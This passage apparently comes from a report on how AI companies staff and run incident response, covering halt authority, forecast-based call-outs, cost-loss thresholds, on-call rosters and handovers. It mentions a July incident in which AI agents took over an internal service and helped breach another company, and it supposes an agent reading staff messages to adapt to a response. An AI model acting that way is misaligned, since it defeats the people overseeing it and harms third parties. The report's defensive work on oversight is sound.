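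The survey answers have the opposite weakness, because giving them takes little effort and outsiders can't check them without seeing the roster or the drill report. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the most complete description of any company in the comparison. It says its emergency plan has an activation threshold and that it can reach contacts in government agencies within 24 hours about particular risks, such as biological or cyber threats. That is close to how a plan under the Incident Command System would work. OpenAI's claim that it could roll back a model is easier to believe, because it did so publicly in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

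Z.ai's 12 hours and OpenAI's 35 seconds are not comparable. Z.ai was describing how long it would take to replace a public model with an earlier version worldwide, while Control Room stops a research job on OpenAI's own machines, and a company could be fast at one and slow at the other.

### Should the person on call be able to halt a model alone?

The main argument for giving one person that power is that it saves time. In the invented example, waiting for the vice president took 50 minutes. That might not matter much in an attack that unfolds over a weekend, but at the start responders don't know how long they have. A pause is also easier to undo than a break-in. Researchers can usually resume a paused run with some loss of time and money, but nobody can recall data that an agent has already posted on the internet.

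Senior managers may also be poorly placed to decide because they are responsible for release dates. An engineer who has heard of executives putting the schedule first, as in the report that Marcus relayed, might hesitate to wake one. She might also hesitate to use her own authority if she expected to have to defend the delay later. A company that wants its staff to stop runs when in doubt should therefore promise in writing that nobody will suffer for a needless halt, and keep that promise the first time such a halt costs it a lot of money.

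The best argument for having a senior person decide is that a halt can hurt people. A hospital or an emergency service may depend on the model, and the engineer reading the logs may not know which customers do. Her expertise helps her judge what the model is doing, but not how much disruption other people should bear to prevent an uncertain harm. It seems reasonable to leave that choice to someone who will have to answer for it publicly.

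A senior person might also know about related events. That advantage exists only where reports reach the top, though.

AI companies already have processes for senior leaders to make less urgent decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. This suits a release planned for months, but it would be a poor way to decide within hours whether to stop an agent.

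The two arguments mostly concern different kinds of halt, so a company can accept both. For a research run, the person on call should be able to stop everything immediately and explain afterwards. For a public model, the same person could be allowed to impose a limited restriction, such as a lower usage limit that exempts essential customers, while a full shutdown would need an executive's approval. If no executive answered within, say, 15 minutes, that authority should pass to the person on call. In the Sunday example, the colleague was sure by 7:00 that something was wrong, so under this rule the model would have stopped at about 7:15 instead of 7:51.

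Restarting should be harder than stopping. A needless halt of a research run wastes hours or days of work, whereas the restart on July 7 was followed by the breach of another company. A company could reasonably require approval from both a senior manager and a specialist in model behavior who had not been running the test. The case for making restarts harder rests heavily on one well-documented incident, and a company with many false alarms might need a faster way to restart.

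Governments can also sometimes order a stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain incidents, but in early September it was still in committee. Neither power is likely to replace the person on call, because an official would first have to learn of the incident. It is also unsettled whether the EU's rules reach a model that a company uses only internally, like the one that did most of the damage in July.

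### The first six hours

After stopping the model, responders should save evidence before anyone settles on an explanation. They should secure the logs, record the exact model version and the test it was running in, and keep the full sequence of instructions and outputs. They should limit access to these records so that nobody alters them by accident. Where possible, they should also keep the affected route into the model closed while specialists try to reproduce the behavior. At this stage, they can record that something abnormal happened without giving a cause.

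One engineer cannot do all of this while also investigating, briefing managers and answering messages. The incident commander should assign the evidence to one person and the attempt to reproduce the behavior to another, ideally someone who knows the model. Reproducing the behavior means running the model again, so it should require the same approval as any other restart and a more isolated environment than the one where the incident began.

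Responders should also write down what they saw separately from what they think it means. On June 27 the on-call staff correctly observed what the agents were doing, then concluded that the run could continue. If they had passed on the observation separately, the people who rebuilt the service on July 5 could have reconsidered it given what they had just found.

Saved evidence can be useful in ways nobody expects. OpenAI's responders had preserved the files containing the Hugging Face credentials that linked the two companies' investigations in July. If staff had wiped the affected systems to resume research, the connection might have taken much longer to find.

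Responders will be under pressure to settle on an explanation early. A company has commercial and legal reasons to want a reassuring account, and for the first few hours only its own staff have access to the evidence. The first written report should therefore include the competing explanations, how confident the responders are in each, and where the responders disagree. For example, it could include a security engineer's view that the agents behaved like an ordinary intruder and a researcher's worry that the agents would try again, because the executive who has to approve the restart needs to see both.

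### What do companies rehearse?

*Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, an October 2026 Tom's Hardware article based on Axios reporting, describes Anthropic, OpenAI and others working through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banks, telecommunications, power or water. The companies' leaders are preparing in private, much as the Pentagon runs war games about a nuclear exchange.

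Such exercises are useful because executives who have already argued about when to shut down a model should decide faster in a real emergency. But the exercises start from a disaster that everyone in the room knows about, and concentrate on its consequences. The delays in the July incident came earlier, when a few on-call staff had to notice a problem, understand it and decide whether to alert anyone. A war game for executives could go well without revealing that the company's pages were going to an engineer's old phone number.

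There is little public evidence that companies rehearse the call-out itself. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had held at least one full live emergency drill in the previous 12 months. It also reported successful tests of rolling back a model and of restricting what a model can do, including on systems used inside the company. Those tests are closer to what an on-call team would have to do at night. However, Z.ai's answer does not include the hour of the drill, the number of participants or their response time, so we cannot tell whether the drill tested the duty roster or only people already at their desks.

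Software companies can run a more demanding test cheaply. A manager could start a harmless research job early one Sunday, send a top-priority page about it without warning, and record when each team answered and when somebody stopped the job. The test would be worth repeating with the first person on the list told not to answer.

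## How early should the wider team be called out?

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the few people who receive a page can stop a run, but somebody still has to decide when to wake everyone else. If that person calls too early, dozens of specialists lose a night's sleep for nothing, and if the call is too late, they miss the decisions they were needed for. Flood services have dealt with this problem for decades, and they call people out on a forecast, before the water rises.

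### How flood services act on a forecast

In England, the Environment Agency responds to floods largely with staff who normally do other jobs there. By January 2024 it had trained more than 4,600 of them for flood roles, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Environment Agency* (Moore, 2024). The Flood Hub's *What do the Environment Agency do during an incident?* explains that some are on call around the clock for one week in eight, while others take up their roles only once an incident begins. Few of them respond at the same time. For two floods that reached about 1,600 properties around New Year 2025, *APPG*, a set of slides for a parliamentary group, puts the response at almost 200 incident staff and another 200 in the field (Cotton, 2025).

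The forecasts come from the Flood Forecasting Centre (2026), which the agency runs with the Met Office, the national weather service. Under its current plan, the centre aims to have 12 forecasters and six duty managers trained and available, and to give three days' notice of significant flooding, or two days' when the cause is surface water. It also aims to settle each month's duty roster by the 15th two months earlier, so forecasters should know by January 15 when they will work in March. The roster is therefore set long before any particular flood, and managers use a forecast of serious flooding to judge when they will need more people than the roster provides.

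The Flood Forecasting Centre's *Flood Guidance Statement*, a daily outlook for the next five days, grades each area by the combined likelihood and impact of flooding. A severe flood that is "possible but not expected" gets the same yellow grade as a minor flood that is probable, and forecasters often flag the severe flood days ahead. They describe a reasonable worst case, so the real flood is often milder, which means the service accepts many false alarms from the start.

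*Decision-making with probabilistic flood forecasts* (Dale and Wicks, 2013) is a guide for the agency on linking such forecasts to staffing. Forecasters run a model 24 times from slightly different starting conditions and count the runs that end in a flood. At the Colne Barrier, which protects Colchester, one run in 24 (4%) would be enough for an informal check on which forecasting staff are free. Three runs (12.5%) would prompt a formal check, so that managers could fill a roster. On November 2, 2010, six and a half days before the possible surge, eight of the 24 runs passed the flood level, which would have justified both steps. The guide's figures are illustrations, so the agency's practice may differ.

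Dutch water boards, the regional authorities that look after dikes, tie their call-outs to river levels. *Crisisbestrijdingsplan van Waterschap Rivierenland Hoogwater* (Knotter and Krikke, 2021) sets out the plan of a board whose land lies between the Rhine and the Maas. Each phase begins 24 hours before the Rhine is due to reach a set level at Lobith, near the German border, if forecasters expect it to keep rising.

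| Phase | Level at Lobith | How often | Who turns out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.00 m | Sometimes several times a year | A coordination team meets, and staff who serve as dike watchers hear that they should stay available |
| 2 | 15.00 m | About once in five years | Staff patrol at least once a day where local levels require it, and volunteers may join them |
| 3 and 4 | 16.50 m and 18.00 m | Once in 20 to 100 years | Staff and volunteers cover the threatened dikes in two 12-hour shifts |

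The board divides its river dikes into 54 patrol sections with three watchers each, or 162 people. Two full shifts would take 324. It can keep such a large reserve because it almost never has to use all of it. On January 12, 2025, for example, WMCN's *Statusbericht Rijn* (2025), a bulletin from the national water management center, forecast a peak of 13.60 meters at Lobith, with a range of 13.45 to 13.65. Even the top of that range was 1.35 meters short of phase 2, so the board had reason to put its staff on notice but not to call out the volunteers.

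Keeping volunteers ready between floods takes some work. Waterschap Limburg holds yearly meetings, often with a field exercise, and pays volunteers for each training session and turnout, according to its *Hoe verloopt een dijkinspectie?* RTV SLOS's *Waterschappen extra alert* reports that another water board, Drents Overijsselse Delta, has a trained high-water brigade of 250 volunteers.

The phases also limit the effort a nationwide alarm takes. On January 4, 2024, 13 of the 21 Dutch boards had their crisis organizations active at the same time, but most went no further than phase 1. In *Landelijk samenwerken tijdens hoogwater*, van Kan and Nieuwenhuis (2024) found that the boards' national association had no up-to-date call list. Several formal and informal lists were in circulation, so people could miss an alert outside office hours or during a holiday.

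### Who was awake in Texas on July 4, 2025?

A flash flood in central Texas killed more than 100 people in Kerr County in the early hours of July 4, 2025, including 27 campers and counselors at Camp Mystic, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. The National Weather Service office responsible for the county had called in extra staff. Jason Runyen, a meteorologist there, told the Associated Press that up to five forecasters were on duty, compared with the usual two in clear weather. The agency said in a statement carried by KEYT that a second Texas office and the regional river forecast center also had extra staff that night.

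During the flood, the office had no warning coordination meteorologist, who works with local officials so that they understand warnings and act on them. According to Scripps News, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) found that nobody had assessed the risk of leaving such posts vacant, and the agency filled this one only in November 2025. Staff told the investigators that the vacancies had not affected their forecasts, their alerts or their support for the county. They were judging their own work, but the timing of the warnings gives their account some support.

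At 7:10 p.m. on July 3, a national forecaster in Maryland wrote to colleagues in Texas about "concerning trends" over the Hill Country, The Kerr County Lead reports. The local office issued a flash flood warning at 1:14 a.m., more than three hours before the sheriff's office first reported flooding at low water crossings, according to the weather service timeline in OPB (2025). At 4:03 a.m., forecasters raised the warning to a flash flood emergency, their most serious level.

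The county's three most senior decision-makers were asleep. William Thomas, the emergency management coordinator, was ill. He slept until 5:30 a.m., when city officials phoned to ask him to mobilize and his wife got him up, according to Gainey's report from a legislative hearing (2025, *Kerr County emergency officials were sleeping when flood hit July 4*). That was 87 minutes after the emergency alert and more than four hours after the first warning. Rob Kelly, the county judge (in Texas, a county's chief executive), was about 100 miles away at Lake Travis and also woke around 5:30, according to Newsday. Deputies on duty phoned the sheriff before dawn.

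More forecasters might have improved the rainfall forecast, which Nim Kidd, the state's emergency management chief, criticized for never predicting as much rain as fell. A sixth forecaster could also have spent the night phoning county officials until one of them picked up. But the office had already issued its warnings, and another person to write them would have made no difference to someone who was asleep. It is harder to say what the officials would have achieved if they had been awake, because nobody can test local officials' testimony that the water came too fast for an adequate response.

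The county's emergency plan allowed either the coordinator or the city manager to direct the response, and city officials took the lead at first because the county's leaders were absent, The Texas Tribune reported. But they did so only once the flood had begun. Thomas testified that his supervisors and the sheriff's leadership knew he was off duty, according to CBS News' *Kerr County emergency official says he was sick and asleep*. He had also missed two calls with state emergency officials the day before. Several people therefore had reason to know he was unavailable, but the testimony gives no sign that anyone took over his phone for the night.

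An AI company could make the mistake of calling in ten analysts while the only person who can approve a shutdown is on a plane. The caller should first contact the people with authority to make decisions, or their deputies, and wait for each to reply before calling anyone else.

### The cost-loss rule

The earlier arithmetic about pausing a research run was an example of what weather forecasters call the cost-loss rule. The rule is to act when the probability of harm is greater than *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of acting and *L* is the loss that acting would avoid.

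Dale and Wicks apply it to closing a sluice that protects ten properties. Closing the sluice costs about £6,000, mostly for disruption to others, and avoids about £300,000 of damage, so the threshold is 2%.

*L* covers only the loss that acting can still prevent, so timing matters. In another of their examples, a flood would do roughly £500,000 of damage in a small community, and sending a warning costs £10,000, including the time of everyone who reacts to it. With less than eight hours' notice, people can save only about 9% of the damage, or £45,000, so the threshold is 22%. With more than eight hours' notice, they can save 19%, and the threshold falls to about 11%. Early action is therefore worthwhile on weaker evidence, which helps because early evidence is usually weak.

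Suppose that halting a model during an AI incident costs $50,000 and avoids a $5 million loss. The threshold for halting is then a 1% chance that the alarm is real. If responders get 100 alarms at exactly that threshold and halt the model every time, they break even, because they spend $5 million and on average prevent one $5 million loss. The other 99 halts are needless. At two alarms a week, that is most of a year of false alarms, and a manager looking back might well conclude that the responders were too nervous, although they had followed the rule exactly.

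Calling out the team is more worthwhile when an alarm's chance of being real is further above the threshold. If each alarm had a 5% chance of being real, 95 in 100 would still be false, but the same $5 million would prevent $25 million of losses.

The weak point of the rule is usually the estimate of *L*. For the Thames Barrier, Dale and Wicks put the cost of one closure at about £100,000. Their estimates of the average damage avoided ranged from £200,000 to £630,000, depending on how high they assumed the water must rise to enter homes in west London and on the margin of error they allowed. The threshold therefore ranged from 50% to 16%. AI companies know far less about their possible losses. If an escaped agent might do anywhere from $1 million to $100 million of damage, the threshold for a $50,000 halt is between 5% and 0.05%. At the lower threshold, responders would have to halt on almost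 anything, and the company would do better to make halts cheaper than to argue about the probability.

### Do false alarms make people stop responding?

The obvious objection to a 1% threshold is that people will stop taking alarms seriously after many false ones. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness...* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which false alarms reduce a community's trust in warnings, and people with less trust prepare less. In the model, trust mattered more where floods were rare, and more as forecasts improved. The paper concludes that forecasters should consider trust when they choose a threshold. Serious AI incidents are also rare, so this may apply to them. But the model assumes that false alarms reduce trust, and it doesn't measure how strong the effect is in real life.

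Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Those areas may have differed in other ways, but we would expect this result if people had learned to ignore the warnings.

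*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports more encouraging results. Participants in the experiment decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. They made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling them the probability of frost improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. A company could easily try this by putting a rough probability in each page. An engineer who reads that an alarm has a 3% chance of being real, and that 3% is enough to act on, has less reason to feel misled when it turns out to be false.

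Security analysts are closer to the people an AI company would call. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centers and interviewed 21. They described high rates of false alarms that they had to check by hand, and attributed most of these to real activity with a legitimate explanation, which analysts may choose to ignore. OpenAI's on-call staff may have read the June 27 alert as legitimate activity. The study is small and records analysts' opinions of their alarms, so it doesn't show how many real attacks they miss because of false alarms.

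On balance, the worry seems justified, but the size of the problem is unknown. Paid responders differ from the public because they have to acknowledge a page. The greater danger is probably that they acknowledge it, see a familiar pattern at a glance and do nothing more.

The rule can include this cost. Suppose each false alarm lowers the chance of a proper response to the next $5 million incident by one percentage point. That costs another $50,000 on average, as much as the halt itself, and roughly doubles the threshold to 2%. Dale and Wicks similarly let a duty officer overrule a marginal recommendation to warn a community that has had many false alarms. They add that the forecasters may need to correct the model or the threshold. An AI company should prefer that correction, because an officer who discounts alarms whenever recent ones were false will eventually discount a real one.

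### Calling people out in stages

A company can also make false alarms cheaper by calling out only a few people at first. Suppose that mobilizing the whole team costs $50,000, three people can assess an alarm for $2,000, and one alarm in 100 is real. Calling out the whole team for all 100 alarms costs $5 million. If the three people assess every alarm first and correctly dismiss 90 of the 99 false ones, they call out the whole team only for the other ten, and the total cost is $700,000.

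Staging delays the full response. If the time spent on assessment lets a tenth of the $5 million loss happen, the total rises to $1.2 million, still less than a quarter of the cost of calling everyone. Staging would cost more than calling everyone only if the delay let more than about 86% of the loss happen. An incident that does its damage within minutes could reach that level, and responders should then halt the model before assessing the incident. The calculation also assumes that the small group recognizes the real alarm, which is a good reason to choose its members carefully.

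The flood services' steps suggest how an AI company might arrange its own.

| Step | In flood services | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Informal checks on who is free at the Colne Barrier, and staff on notice in the Dutch board's phase 1 | Specialists and their managers get a message asking them to stay reachable for 12 hours, and reply to it |
| Assess | Formal checks for a roster at the barrier, and daily patrols in phase 2 | A security engineer, a specialist in the model's behavior and someone who may order a halt join one call |
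| Mobilize | Volunteers and round-the-clock shifts from phase 3 | The incident commander calls in the other teams and sets up shifts |

The first step takes so little effort that a company could take it on very weak evidence. Dale and Wicks suggest mobilizing staff even at an 8% chance of flooding, when the threshold is 10%, if doing so costs almost nothing and gives the staff some practice. The replies matter more than the message because they show who is unavailable. If Kerr County had requested confirmation on the evening of July 3, it could have learned that its coordinator was ill and its judge was away, with several hours left to find someone else.

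The company should decide beforehand what moves a response to the next step. For example, it might require the assessment group to call in the wider team when the group can't explain the alarm within 30 minutes, when trouble appears in a second system, or when the work needs a skill that none of the group's three members has.

There also needs to be a rule for standing people down. The Dutch board leaves phase 3 only when the Rhine has dropped to 16.45 meters at Lobith, five centimeters below the level that triggered the phase, and is still falling. The gap keeps the board from sending volunteers home and calling them back an hour later. An AI company could require several quiet hours after a halt before it releases its specialists.

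### Where the comparison with floods breaks down

Rhine floods come with days of notice, but the first sign of an AI incident may be an alert about harm that has already begun, so flash floods are a closer comparison. The Flood Forecasting Centre's *Rapid Flood Guidance* (2026) is a summer service for responders who have three hours or less to decide. With so little time, the response depends almost entirely on who is already on duty and whether the others answer the phone.

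AI companies can forecast some risks in a way that flood services can't, because they choose when to do risky things. OpenAI knew in advance that it would resume cybersecurity testing on July 7 and launch new batches of agents on July 10 and 11. It could have treated those dates like a forecast storm and put specialists on notice for the days that followed. This would not help with a misuse wave, because the attackers choose when it begins. Dale and Wicks recommend acting at a lower probability on a holiday weekend if visitors put more people at risk. A company could also act at a lower probability at weekends, because fewer of its staff are at work to limit the damage.

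The probabilities are also much less reliable. Dale and Wicks treat reliability as the main limitation of their method. Floods forecast at 60% should happen about 60% of the time, and forecasters can check this against years of records. No company has had enough serious AI incidents to do the same, so a figure of 1% for an unfamiliar alarm is mostly a guess. Responders could write down an estimate for each alarm and compare it with what they later find. After a few hundred alarms, they would know whether they tend to overestimate, at least for the common kinds of alarm.

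Finally, unlike a flood, an attacker or AI agent may react to the response. An attacker who notices the defenders may hurry, go quiet until the extra staff have gone home, or set off false alarms to exhaust them. An agent that can read the company's messages might also change its behavior after a call-out. This weakens the case for escalating one visible step at a time. Responders who suspect such an opponent should summon the assessment group by telephone, outside the affected systems. If harm is already under way, they should halt the model before making any calls.

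## How is expert cover kept up around the clock?

Having someone on duty at all times means covering all 168 hours of the week. The number of people it takes is:

people needed = seats × 168 ÷ productive hours per person per week

A seat is a position that somebody must occupy at every hour, which is 168 hours a week. Someone who works 40 hours a week but spends nine weeks of the year on holiday, ill or in training contributes 43 × 40 = 1,720 productive hours a year, or about 33 a week. One seat therefore takes 168 ÷ 33, or about 5.1 people, and two seats take just over ten.

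These figures include no slack. If each of three daily shifts overlaps the next by half an hour for a handover, covering the seat takes 178.5 hours of work a week and 5.4 people. If people stay four years on average, a team that size loses someone about every nine months, and if each replacement needs six months of training before working alone, covering the seat takes about six people. A company that hires exactly five will eventually leave the seat empty, probably at night or over a holiday.

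On-call cover takes less of people's working time because they can sleep or do other work until a page arrives, but they respond more slowly. Great Circle's *How often should your engineers be on call* (2018) explains that an engineer who must start work within 30 minutes can go out to dinner with a laptop, while one who has five minutes can hardly leave home or the office. An on-call engineer also doesn't start on an incident until a page goes out, which took 80 minutes in the invented Sunday example.

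### How security operations centers divide the work

A SOC usually sorts its analysts into tiers. Tier 1 analysts watch the incoming alerts, close the harmless ones and pass the rest to tier 2, whose analysts work out what happened and how far it has spread. Tier 3 specialists, in forensics for example, take the hardest cases and look for attacks that set off no alert. A SOC can operate with far fewer staff by keeping only tier 1 on shift overnight and putting the other tiers on call.

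The arrangement depends heavily on the judgment of the least experienced person, because nobody above tier 1 sees an alert that tier 1 has closed. One remedy is to require analysts to escalate any alert they can't explain within, say, 15 minutes. That would not catch alerts they explain wrongly.

The SANS Institute, a security training organization, surveys these centers every year. Crowley (2025) reports in *SANS SOC Survey 2025* that 79% of them operate around the clock and that the most commonly reported staff size is ten full-time employees. By the formula, ten people fill just under two seats. That leaves nobody for engineering or threat intelligence, which Crowley expects the same ten people to cover. Many centers that report running around the clock must therefore have one person on duty at 4 a.m., or rely on on-call staff or an outside firm.

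Of the 443 respondents who described how they handle alerts, 183 (41%) outsourced some or all of the work. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, adds that organizations often use an outside firm to monitor after hours, or as a first line that escalates to their own staff. An AI company could do the same for suspicious logins. Alerts about a model's behavior would be harder to outsource, because the analysts would need to see records of an unreleased model and know what was normal for it.

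Larger organizations can avoid night work by placing teams in different time zones, with each team handing open cases to the next at the end of its day. This "follow the sun" model was the third most common structure in the 2026 survey, after a single central team (33%) and cloud-based services (24%). Three sites eight hours apart, each working a normal week, cover 120 of the week's 168 hours, leaving the 48 hours of the weekend uncovered. OpenAI's alert of July 19 arrived just after 1 p.m. London time on a Sunday, so even a British office would have needed a weekend roster.

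Neither survey gives a turnover rate. In 2025 the most common length of stay was three to five years (31% of answers), and only 4% of respondents said staff stay ten years or more. If the average is about four years, a team of ten loses two or three people a year. The 2026 survey found that 59% of security leaders thought management paid close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, while only 32% of practitioners agreed. Some of that gap may reflect differences between employers, because the 69 leaders and 444 practitioners answered separate questionnaires, though Crowley treats it as two views of the same organizations.

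Centers also borrow people. In the 2025 survey, 48% said they call on internal staff for whom incident response is an occasional duty. This is surge staffing on a small scale, and it works only if those people's usual managers will release them.

### Google's limits on on-call work

*Being On-Call*, a chapter of Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, sets norms for how much on-call work people can sustain and gives the most detailed published reasoning for them.

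| Subject | Norm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Typically 5 minutes for services that users see directly, 30 for less urgent systems | A service that must work 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter |
| Share of time on call | At most 25% | Engineers should spend at least half their time on projects, and other routine work takes up to a quarter |
| Team size | At least eight at one site, or six at each of two | With two people always on call in week-long shifts, eight people each serve one week in four |
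| Incidents | At most two per 12-hour shift | An incident takes about six hours on average, including repairs and the postmortem |
| Practice | On call at least once or twice a quarter | Engineers who are rarely on call lose touch with the system |

Keeping people on call takes much less staff time than filling seats around the clock. Two seats need about ten people who do nothing else. Two on-call positions need eight people, but each spends at most a quarter of their time on call, which adds up to the work of at most two people.

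Google prefers to split on-call work between two sites when a service is big enough to justify them, because night shifts harm people's health and each site can cover its own daytime hours. With six engineers per site and two of them on call at a time, each engineer serves one week in three, for 12 hours a day. Using two sites requires more coordination. Google also compensates on-call work with money or time off up to a cap, which in practice limits how much any one person takes on.

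The minimum team size has a drawback. According to an article published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, managers often justified such large teams by making one team responsible for several services. Some of these services differed so much that on-call engineers had to keep too much in their heads. An AI company could easily repeat this mistake by filling a rotation with eight specialists who each know a different model. The roster would look complete, but on most nights the person on call would not know the model that triggered the alert.

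These norms are based on Google's experience, and the company doesn't compare its teams with teams that worked differently. The six-hour average comes from ordinary outages, but a loss-of-control event could last for days. One on-call engineer with one backup can't handle that alone.

### A 28-hour response at Amazon Web Services

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, shows how long technical responders may have to keep working. It began just before midnight on Sunday, October 19, 2025. The times below come from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The last column gives the hours that a hypothetical engineer who got up at 7 a.m. that Sunday would have been awake.

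| Pacific time | What happened | Time since start | Hours awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 11:48 p.m. | A software fault cuts off DynamoDB, a database service that many others rely on | – | 16.8 |
| Monday, 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the source of the outage | 50 min | 17.6 |
| 2:25 a.m. | They restore the database, but the system that manages AWS's rented servers fails to recover | 2 h 37 min | 19.4 |
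| 4:14 a.m. | After several attempts, they limit incoming work and restart parts of that system | 4 h 26 min | 21.2 |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects a knock-on fault in the load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers | 7 h 4 min | 23.9 |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off an automatic process that was removing healthy equipment | 9 h 48 min | 26.6 |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends | 14 h 32 min | 31.3 |
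| Tuesday, 4:05 a.m. | Staff finish repairing Redshift, a data analysis service | 28 h 17 min | 45.1 |

The 109 minutes from 2:25 to 4:14 a.m. on Monday most resemble an AI incident. AWS had no established procedure for recovering the server management system from this state, so engineers tried one step after another while taking care not to make things worse. Probably only people who knew that system well could do this. Earlier that night, engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before the recovery could continue. An AI company should check that its staff can still page each other and read logs when its main systems are down.

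No single shift could have covered all of this. With 12-hour shifts changing at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., responders would have handed over twice, the first time between the detection of the load balancer problem at 6:52 and its fix at 9:36. With eight-hour shifts changing at midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., they would have handed over four times, starting 12 minutes after the outage began.

These shift times are invented because AWS does not give the real ones. AWS says the engineering teams for the affected services joined immediately, but not how many people joined, who was in command, when one group relieved another, or whether anyone worked through the night and the following day. The outage began at 7:48 on Monday morning, Dublin time, so staff in Europe could have taken over much of the work, but AWS does not say where its responders were.

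After a major failure, AWS promises to publish the scope, the contributing factors and the actions taken. That list also omits staffing, so outsiders can't tell whether tired or overloaded staff contributed to any delay. For example, some customers had load balancer errors from 5:30 a.m., 82 minutes before the monitoring systems detected the fault. Busy engineers might have missed early signs, or there might have been none to see.

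### What long hours do to performance

Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, compared tiredness with drunkenness in the same 40 people. The volunteers stayed awake for 28 hours in one session, and in another drank alcohol every half hour until their average blood alcohol reached 0.10%. Throughout both sessions they took a computer test of hand-eye coordination. After 17 hours awake they performed about as badly as with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for driving in many countries, and after 24 hours about as badly as at 0.10%.

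In *Moderate sleep deprivation produces impairments...*, Williamson and Feyer (2000) gave a wider set of tests to 39 people, most of them from the transport industry. After 17 to 19 hours without sleep, the participants did as badly on some tests as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, or worse. They also responded up to 50% more slowly on some tests.

The engineer in the table would have passed 17 hours awake at midnight, 12 minutes into the outage, and 24 hours at 7 a.m. The studies don't establish that this engineer was effectively drunk while restarting servers, because the laboratory tasks were short and monotonous, whereas diagnosing a fault is absorbing and colleagues can catch mistakes. But a wrong command to a system that nobody has a procedure for might do a great deal of damage, unlike a slip on a coordination test. The studies justify a limit on hours, but a company can't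 use them to determine exactly what that limit should be.

They also concern people who had stayed awake, whereas someone paged at 5 a.m. has usually been asleep for several hours. The problem for that person is grogginess in the first few minutes, and having a second person on the call guards against it better than limiting hours does.

Whatever shift limit a company sets, it should count the hours from when people got up. The federal wildfire standards treat a shift of more than 16 hours as an exception. If the AWS engineer had worked a 16-hour shift counted from the start of the outage, it would have ended at 3:48 on Monday afternoon, almost 33 hours after the engineer got up. When an incident starts late in the evening, the commander should begin looking for replacements in the first hour, while everyone on the call still feels fine.

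### What happens at a handover?

Replacing tired people creates another risk, because the new shift knows only what the old one passes on. The best-known evidence comes from hospitals. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) studied nine children's hospital programs in North America before and after junior doctors learned a handoff method called I-PASS. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

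Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no comparison group of hospitals that kept their usual handovers, so other improvements over the same period may have contributed. But harm that nobody could have prevented hardly changed, as we would expect if better handovers were responsible. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine sites. The hospitals also introduced the method along with training and observation, so it is hard to say how much each part helped.

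A technology company can't use the 23% figure to predict its own results, because a doctor hands over many patients a day, most with familiar illnesses, while an incident commander hands over one unfamiliar problem. The format still transfers easily. In a handover note on June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff might have graded the problem as unresolved, summarized how the agents were exchanging messages and asked somebody to find out why. Their contingency plan could have been to stop the run if the agents took over the internal service.

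That plan would have applied on July 5, when responders found such a takeover. But they were not simply the next shift, so a handover note might never have reached them. A handover format helps with an incident that continues from one day to the next, but a concern that somebody has set aside belongs on a standing list.

Shorter shifts reduce tiredness but require more handovers. For an unfamiliar problem, 12-hour shifts with a generous overlap seem a reasonable compromise, provided people start them rested. Staggering the shift changes so that the commander and the main specialist don't leave at the same time would also help.

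### Why are specialists the hardest seat to fill?

Companies often can't hire enough people who can interpret a model's behavior, though the formula assumes they can. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman in May 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). A safety rotation that follows Google's norm needs eight of them, or 4%.

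This is harder than it sounds, because the 200 include people who build guardrails, write the rules for models' behavior or investigate misuse, and many of them might not be much help with an agent's logs at night. Almost nobody knows a new model well at first, either.

Individual teams can be very small. OpenAI's mission alignment team had seven employees when the company disbanded it in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team promoted the company's mission and may have had no part in incident response, so it is only an example of team size. If seven people shared a rotation with two always on call, each would be on call 29% of the time, which is above Google's limit. If two left, that share would rise to 40%, and the remaining five would have more reason to leave too.

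The Sunday example had only three specialists. With one on call at a time, each would be on call every third week. If an incident needed one of them awake at all times for a week, each would work 56 hours, which they could probably manage once, and nobody would check their conclusions except at handovers.

### Getting more cover from the same specialists

The cheapest remedy would be to staff a desk around the clock with security analysts who have the authority to halt a research run, and to keep the specialists on call. The desk would take five or six analysts, who are much easier to hire than specialists.

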